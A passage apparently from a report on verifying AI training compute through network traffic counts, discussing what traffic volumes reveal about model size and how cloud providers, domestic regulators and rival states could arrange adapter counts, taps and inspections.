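Traffic counts could also reveal details of the owner's work. In the example, each adapter sends 32 GB per step. If the verifier guesses that the job uses a ring all-reduce, which sends about twice the gradient's size, it can infer a gradient of 16 GB and a model of about eight billion parameters. Encryption would not hide the volume. Reporting only five-minute totals would hide individual steps but would also make short bursts harder to detect. Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge that traffic data could reveal something about the models but think the risk is easy to reduce.

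### Arrangements for three kinds of verifier

A cloud provider with tenants needs only the simplest version. The provider can run the admission service itself, use DPUs to keep tenants away from the adapter settings, and compare the two counts to find faults or intrusions. It has little reason to pay for taps, because it controls the switches and adapters and has no motive to falsify its own counts.

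A domestic regulator cannot rely on the owner's honesty, but it can impose fines, enter the building and protect whistleblowers. It should control the signed list and receive the counts directly, while the owner keeps running the network. Its inspectors would run the acceptance test and survey the cabling without notice. Taps on the outside connections would be worth adding because they are cheap. The regulator could reserve internal taps for owners whose counts repeatedly fail to match.

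Rival states need much more evidence. Cankaya recommends that each state distrust any chip it did not make itself, even after inspecting it. A state that distrusts NVIDIA's chips could not rely on an attestation from an NVIDIA adapter, so the switch and adapter counts would only be useful for deciding where to look. The main evidence would have to come from continuous physical monitoring, the layers that do not depend on the network, and taps that each side can check with its own equipment. Cankaya also doubts that coarse measurements, such as the share of computing spent on training, could detect secret development, and wants evidence that identifies each workload. This evidence would be hardest to collect inside copper-connected racks, where neither side could add a tap without the manufacturer's help.
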